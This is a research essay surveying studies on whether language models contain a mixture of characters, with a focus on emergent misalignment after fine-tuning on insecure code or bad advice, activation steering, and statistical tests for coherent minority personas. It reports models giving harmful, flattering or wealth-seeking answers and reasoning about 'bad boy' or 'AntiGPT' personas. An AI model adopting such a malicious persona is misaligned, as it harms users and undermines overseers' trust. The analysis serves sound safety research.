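Some behaviour is predictable before a model writes its first token. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B would call an external tool, such as a volume control, in response to a request. The probes used activations from just before the first token of written reasoning. Given one request that led to a tool call and one that didn't, the probes gave the first a higher score more than 90% of the time for both models on each of two sets of requests.

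The signal also had a causal effect: steering along the tool-call direction reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the set of requests, while steering along a direction from an unrelated true/false task reversed none. When a decision changed, the written reasoning often supported the new one. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) likewise used activations from before the first output token to predict other behaviour, such as declining to answer.

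These probes compare different requests, so they detect a leaning that all runs of a request share, not a decision already made in each run. If a request leads to a tool call in 60% of runs, the activations before the first token are the same in every run, so no probe reading them can predict the outcome correctly in more than 60% of runs.

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) came closer to the question about personas by sampling every prompt repeatedly. They tested four open-weight reasoning models at temperature 1 on six kinds of behaviour, including refusing requests, flattering users and seeking wealth. Depending on the model and behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes within ten runs.

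The researchers then cut each response off after every sentence and had the model complete it ten times from each cut to estimate how likely the behaviour was at that point. Linear probes on activations at the end of each sentence identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time.

A probe trained only on the final answers did much worse, especially early in the reasoning. Recognising that a text is flattering is evidently different from predicting that it will become flattering. Persona vectors extracted from finished replies may therefore largely reflect text already written.

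Kortukov and colleagues trained each probe on 100 prompts and tested it on 100 others, so part of its accuracy may come from detecting prompts on which the behaviour is common. Accuracy among runs of the same prompt would be more relevant here.

They also give an example in which the model complied 70% of the time after a first sentence beginning with "Okay" and 40% of the time after one beginning with "Alright". If this came from a mixture of two characters, one that always complied and one that never did, the compliant one would have to favour "Okay" over "Alright" 3.5 times as strongly as the other did. That seems a lot to learn about a character from one word. But each percentage comes from only ten completions, so the gap is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance.

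These probes detect differences that develop between runs, which the other studies don't, but each probe predicts only one behaviour. A probe trained on refusals would be evidence of a persona only if it also predicted something else about the same run, such as whether the model will later flatter the user.

### Characters that steering may create

Steering can change a network's activations to values it might never have computed by itself. A character that appears under steering may therefore be a product of the intervention rather than one of the model's usual characters.

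The Assistant Axis somewhat supports this objection. When Lu and colleagues steered very strongly away from the Assistant, Llama and Gemma began to write in a mystical, theatrical style, while Qwen often invented a human life story. The researchers had chosen the direction only to lead away from the Assistant, not toward any particular persona. Bigelow and colleagues also found that their formula failed at high steering strengths. They suspect that such steering pushes activations outside the region where the model's beliefs are defined.

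One answer is to stay within the range that activations normally occupy. Lu and colleagues tried this with a method called activation capping, which replaces h with

h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. If the activation's position h·v is above the threshold τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula moves it up to τ. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of ordinary and role-playing replies, which was about the average position of the Assistant. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. Since τ is a position that the model often reaches without help, it is harder to dismiss this effect as an artefact.

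Kortukov and colleagues sample several candidates for the next sentence and keep the one that the probe rates most likely to lead to the desired behaviour. They add nothing to the activations, so the model itself writes every sentence. But choosing the best of four candidates ten times in a row can make a particular text up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. Without this selection, the model could still produce a character found this way, but perhaps extremely rarely.

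Another reply is that the directions exist before anyone uses them to change the model's character. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from instruction-tuned models and used it to steer the corresponding base models, which then wrote more often as therapists and consultants. Nadaf (2026) tested this more directly on Qwen2.5 14B Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by having the model read the same reply twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as cautious. Because the reply was identical both times, the difference in activations over its words reflected who was supposed to be speaking.

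Nadaf found four main directions of this kind for each of four subjects. The sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. When he added the directions to the untouched model, up to 45% of its answers were misaligned but still coherent, while adding a random direction had no such effect. When he removed the directions throughout training on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was meant to learn, so the intervention may have removed its ability to represent any bad character.

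These results come from one model, but they are good evidence that the directions existed before the training that brought out the misbehaviour. They don't show whether the reckless character was among the model's usual ones. In a separate test, the untouched model gave no misaligned answers in 400 replies to eight questions. If the character had produced 1% of replies, the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%. A model can therefore have a direction for a character, and steering can make that character appear, even if the character has almost no weight in ordinary runs.

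## Whether rare choices come from a coherent minority character

A character with very little weight would be detectable, if at all, in a model's rare choices. Suppose a model takes the safe £50 in 97% of runs and the gamble in the other 3%. The gambles may be slips by a single cautious character, or they may reflect the settled preference of a bold character that appears in about 3% of runs.

The difference matters to anyone who asks the model more than one question. If each of 20 answers in a conversation has an independent 3% chance of being reckless, 46% of conversations will contain at least one reckless answer. If the reckless answers instead come from a reckless character that lasts for a whole conversation, only about 3% of conversations will contain any, but nearly every answer in them will be reckless.

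### Asking a related question

The test is to ask a second question in the same run after the model gambles, one that a bold character would answer unusually, such as whether to put an emergency fund into one company's shares. Suppose the model answers yes in 3% of runs where this is the only question. If the gambles are slips, it should also answer yes about 3% of the time after a gamble. If they come from a bold character that nearly always answers yes, it should do so about 95% of the time.

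Collecting 30 gambles takes 1,000 runs on average, but a researcher who stops at 1,000 will have fewer than 30 nearly half the time. About 1,300 runs give a 95% chance of getting at least 30. If the gambles are random slips, about one of the 30 follow-ups should get a yes, compared with 28 or 29 if they come from a bold character.

Five gambles would be enough to tell these two cases apart. A larger sample is useful because both explanations may be partly true. Suppose the bold character gambles 95% of the time and the cautious one slips in 1% of its runs. For gambles to make up 3% of the total, the bold character's weight w must satisfy

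0.95w + 0.01(1 − w) = 0.03

which gives w = 0.021. The bold character then accounts for 67% of the gambles. If both characters answer the follow-up as firmly as they answered the first question, the share of yeses after a gamble is

0.67 × 0.95 + 0.33 × 0.01 = 0.64

With 30 gambles, the standard error of this share is about 9 percentage points, small enough to rule out both 3% and 95%.

A rare choice can reveal a minority character only if the majority character is very consistent. Persona X in the earlier example picks its less favoured option 5% of the time, so those picks alone would outnumber all the gambles here.

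The rarer a choice is, the more runs it takes to collect examples of it. If a model makes a choice once in 1,000 runs, collecting 30 examples takes about 30,000 runs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n will almost always contain no cases, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

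### Writing the rare answer into the context

If the model replies with a single letter, experimenters don't need to wait for it to gamble. They can type in the gamble's letter as the model's reply, which by the same-state argument has the same effect as the model choosing it. The follow-up probability is therefore the same after every gamble, so it makes no sense to ask which of the 30 gambles were slips.

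The shortcut is unreliable if the model reasons first, because the preceding text then differs between runs. If r is a reasoning text, the share of yeses after a gamble is

P(yes | gamble) = Σᵣ P(r | gamble) × P(yes | r, gamble)

where P(r | gamble) ∝ P(r) × P(gamble | r). Runs that end in a gamble therefore contain more than their share of the reasoning that leads to gambling.

For example, a model may usually write a careful paragraph about savings, but in 3% of runs write that life is short and then gamble. If an experimenter inserts the gamble after the careful paragraph, the model would almost never have written the resulting text itself. The model's next answer then shows how it continues after a contradiction, not what the bold character would do. Leaving out the reasoning doesn't help, because ordinary runs contain it.

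A researcher who can read the logits can correct for this by sampling many reasoning texts, writing in the gamble after each, and weighting each follow-up by the probability that the model would have gambled there. This saves a lot of work if that probability is about 3% after every text. If a few texts account for nearly all the gambles, the weighted average depends on those few, and the researcher needs about as many runs as before. The probabilities are also informative, because a gamble that follows a careful argument for the £50 looks much more like a slip than one the reasoning led up to.

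### Consistency with an earlier slip

Even a 95% rate of matching answers would not prove that a bold character made the first choice, because earlier answers can influence later ones. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that models rely too heavily on their own previous answers, including incorrect ones. A bold first answer given by chance could therefore lead to more bold answers.

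As before, the follow-up should seem unrelated to the first question, and the matching answer should have a different letter from the first answer. After a question about gambling money, a researcher might ask whether the speaker would sign a lease without reading it. The matching answer must also be rare when the model gets the follow-up alone, since the model would often give a popular answer anyway.

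Two controls would help further:

- **An equally rare answer that says little about character.** If the model picks the number 29 out of 30 in 3% of runs, a researcher can type that answer and then ask about the lease. If this also makes signing more likely, odd answers may just lead to more odd answers.
- **The same gamble by someone else.** The user can mention that a brother took the gamble. If this shifts the model's answer about the lease as much as its own gamble does, the subject of gambling is enough to explain the shift.

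With a reasoning model, the researcher can also delete the gamble and keep the reasoning that led to it. If the unusual answers continue, the model isn't just following its earlier choice. But the reasoning may contain a clear statement of boldness, and the model could be staying consistent with that statement.

### Emergent misalignment

The insecure-code experiment is the best-known case of a model sometimes answering like a different character, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The trained model still gave many harmless answers to unrelated questions.

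The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they selected afterwards to show interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Collecting 30 misaligned answers would take about 150 runs at the first rate and 500 at the second.

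Other training data give different rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used three sets of bad advice and sampled eight answers to each of 168 questions. *Position* (2026), a critique of human-like explanations of misalignment, used unusual but harmless preferences and sampled 150 answers to each of eight questions.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, eight selected questions | 20% |
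| Insecure code, 48 questions fixed in advance | 6% |
| Bad medical advice | 26.8% |
| Risky financial advice | 34.5% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 27.3% |
| Aesthetic preferences | 5.9% of coherent answers |
| Scatological preferences | 4.5% of coherent answers |

The models and scoring rules differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The effect is also less general than the table may suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds than they did after training on secure code.

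### Clusters by question, format and run

These rates don't show whether misaligned answers cluster in particular conversations. If each conversation included many questions, independent slips would be scattered across conversations and questions. A malicious minority character would instead give misaligned answers throughout some conversations, and questions that provoke bad answers would get them in every conversation. The usual evaluation asks only one question per conversation, so it can show clustering by question but not by conversation.

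Bad answers clearly cluster by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 or 100 answers per question and give an example in which harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100. The model's activations on the question before the harmful training predicted 20% to 50% of the variance in the scores afterwards, so part of what makes a question provoke bad answers exists before that training.

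Format matters even more. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to plain questions were misaligned. The rate was 25.0% when the system prompt told the model to write its answer as a string in a Python template. In another experiment, they trained the model on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. None of its answers to someone bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were.

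A malicious character with a fixed weight fits these figures badly. If the usual Assistant never gives misaligned answers, the character's weight must be at least 25%, the highest misaligned share on any question. Yet it would have to behave well in more than 98% of its answers to plain questions. More plausibly, the template changes the weight. If the character always answers badly, raising its weight from 0.4% to 25% requires the template to be about 83 times as likely in the character's conversations as in the Assistant's. That ratio isn't absurd, because the insecure code came in a similar format and the helpful conversations didn't.

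Research on forecasting rare behaviour also focuses on individual queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave each query an elicitation probability, the share of sampled replies that show the behaviour. An average of 3% over 1,000 queries could mean that 30 queries always produce the behaviour or that all 1,000 produce it 3% of the time. Sampling each query repeatedly distinguishes these cases. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

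To forecast the highest probability in a large set of queries, they convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and use the fact that the top scores grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of queries. With 900 queries, their forecasts for 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of tests on requests for dangerous information. They calculate the chance of at least one failure as

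1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

The formula is correct when each query gets one reply in its own conversation. If several queries share a conversation, a persistent character would make failures occur together, and the formula would overestimate how many conversations contain at least one failure.

### Whether the misaligned answers share a character

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) come closer to the follow-up test in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by asking misaligned models about themselves. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and had each version choose, in 150 trials, whether a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system fit it better.

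The versions trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned description every time, although they also gave harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues call the first pattern a coherent persona and the second an inverted persona.

The inverted pattern is hard to explain with a simple persona mixture. Suppose a malicious character appears in 3% of runs and always recognises itself in the misaligned description. The chance of never seeing it in 150 independent trials is about 1%. If the character appears in 10% of runs, the chance falls to about one in seven million. A defender of the mixture explanation could reply that a malicious character would lie about itself, or that asking it to describe an AI system might make the model return to its usual Assistant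 character. Both replies are possible, but no independent evidence supports them here.

Weckauff and colleagues also showed the models one of their own replies beside an alternative and asked which they would be more likely to write. The insecure-code model picked its own reply 97% of the time when that reply was harmless and 14% when it was very harmful. One would expect this if a rare character wrote the harmful replies and the usual Assistant judged them later, but also if a single chooser wrote them by mistake and recognised them as untypical.

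All versions of the model gave harmful answers to more of the 350 questions when the researchers took the worst of ten answers instead of one. For the insecure-code version, at least one of the ten answers was harmful on 65% of the questions. A 10% chance of harm per answer would produce this figure if the chance were the same for every question. If some questions are more provocative than others, the average chance must be higher. So the model can give both harmful and harmless answers to the same question, but this comparison can't show whether its harmful answers to different questions come from one coherent character.

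A direct version of the follow-up test would be to ask the model to choose a description right after it gives a harmful answer, in the same conversation. If a malicious character wrote the harmful answers, the model should choose the misaligned description much more often there than in fresh conversations. This test would need the controls for consistency described above, because a harmful answer earlier in the conversation gives any speaker, malicious or not, a good reason to choose that description.

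### A shift in weights and its rivals

Marks and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to a shift in persona weights. Studies of persona features inside the model offer some support for this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that steering single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

Written reasoning gives more direct evidence. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or characters such as "AntiGPT" in its reasoning. The original model more often mentioned answering as ChatGPT. A model can evidently mention different characters in different runs of the same prompt before it answers. This would support a persona mixture if the runs that mention a bad character also contained most of the bad answers, and if the model kept giving bad answers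 when those runs continued with unrelated questions.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the behaviour is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how close each question was to the training questions in the original model's activations. The trained model gave worse answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and a score for evil. Across four models tested on a broader set of questions, this correlation was −0.75 after harmful training but only −0.08 when a prompt told the original model to be evil. They conclude that the training doesn't create a general evil persona.

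This objection is strong against a character that answers every question the same way, but weaker against persona mixtures in general. If similarity to the training data raises the malicious character's weight, a mixture would produce the same correlation. The average for the evil prompt also obscures a wide range across models, from −0.66 to +0.69. And these results come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so they can't explain why one question gets both good and bad answers.

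Li and colleagues' sampling experiment is harder to reconcile with a settled character. They added random tokens to the end of eight questions and drew 30 answers to each version. The average evil score varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 across versions, depending on the model. A change in persona weights can describe this result but is not a very useful explanation of it, because a few meaningless tokens would be enough to change the weights that much.

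Another possibility is that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep up any character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer 30 questions about morality under each of 100 persona prompts, ten times each, at a temperature of only 0.1. They measured robustness as the inverse of the average standard deviation between repeated answers. Robustness fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss would probably have happened without harmful content.

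After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's answers to the same question under the same persona differed by at least four points on a 0-to-5 scale in 109 of 3,000 cases. This happened in two cases after training on secure code and in none before training. Such large jumps suggest that some misaligned answers come from randomness within a persona, but they could also come from occasional switches to another character. Checking whether the extreme answers occur together in one conversation would help distinguish these explanations.

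Schreiber and Goldstein see the problem as overtraining. In the models that became misaligned, 93% of the coding skill on average had developed before the misalignment appeared, and stopping training early often prevented it. This explains when the bad answers begin better than it explains whether they come from a coherent character, because either a character's weight in the mixture or general damage to the model could increase late in training.

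### Rare answers that keep coming back

Repetition can at least show that a rare answer isn't a one-off accident. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, asked nine models for ranked lists of 25 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. They used two wordings and up to three temperatures, with five lists for each combination. They then grouped similar answers into concepts and looked for rare concepts that kept recurring.

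For each concept, they calculated a salience score

S = (1/N) × Σ (L − R + 1)/L

where N is the number of lists, L is the length of a list and R is the concept's rank in it. The sum covers only lists that contain the concept. The score combines frequency and rank, so it can hide the distinction that matters here. An answer in last place on every list scores 0.04, and so does one that comes first on 4% of lists and is missing from the rest. The first looks like a minor thought that every run shares, while the second could be the favourite of a minority character.

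A rare choice that recurs across temperatures isn't evidence of a character either, because a slip with a fixed probability will also recur with enough samples. For a single-token choice between two options, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces a 3% share to about 0.1%, whatever its cause. Wording also had a large effect. An instruction to think beyond first instincts made more than half of the concepts new on 65 of the 100 questions.

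Wigler and Tsfasman also tested five persona prompts. A simple classifier identified the model from a set of answers 87.7% of the time. Given the model, it identified the persona 32.3% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The persona prompts therefore changed the answers somewhat, but much less than switching models did.

The lists could support a better test, because each one contains 25 answers from a single run. If a minority character produces the rare answers, a list with one of them should contain others that suit the same character. But related ideas will also appear together even without such a character, so asking several unrelated questions in each run would be more convincing. The samples would also have to be much larger, because with at most 30 lists per model and question, an answer that appears in 3% of lists will turn up only about once.
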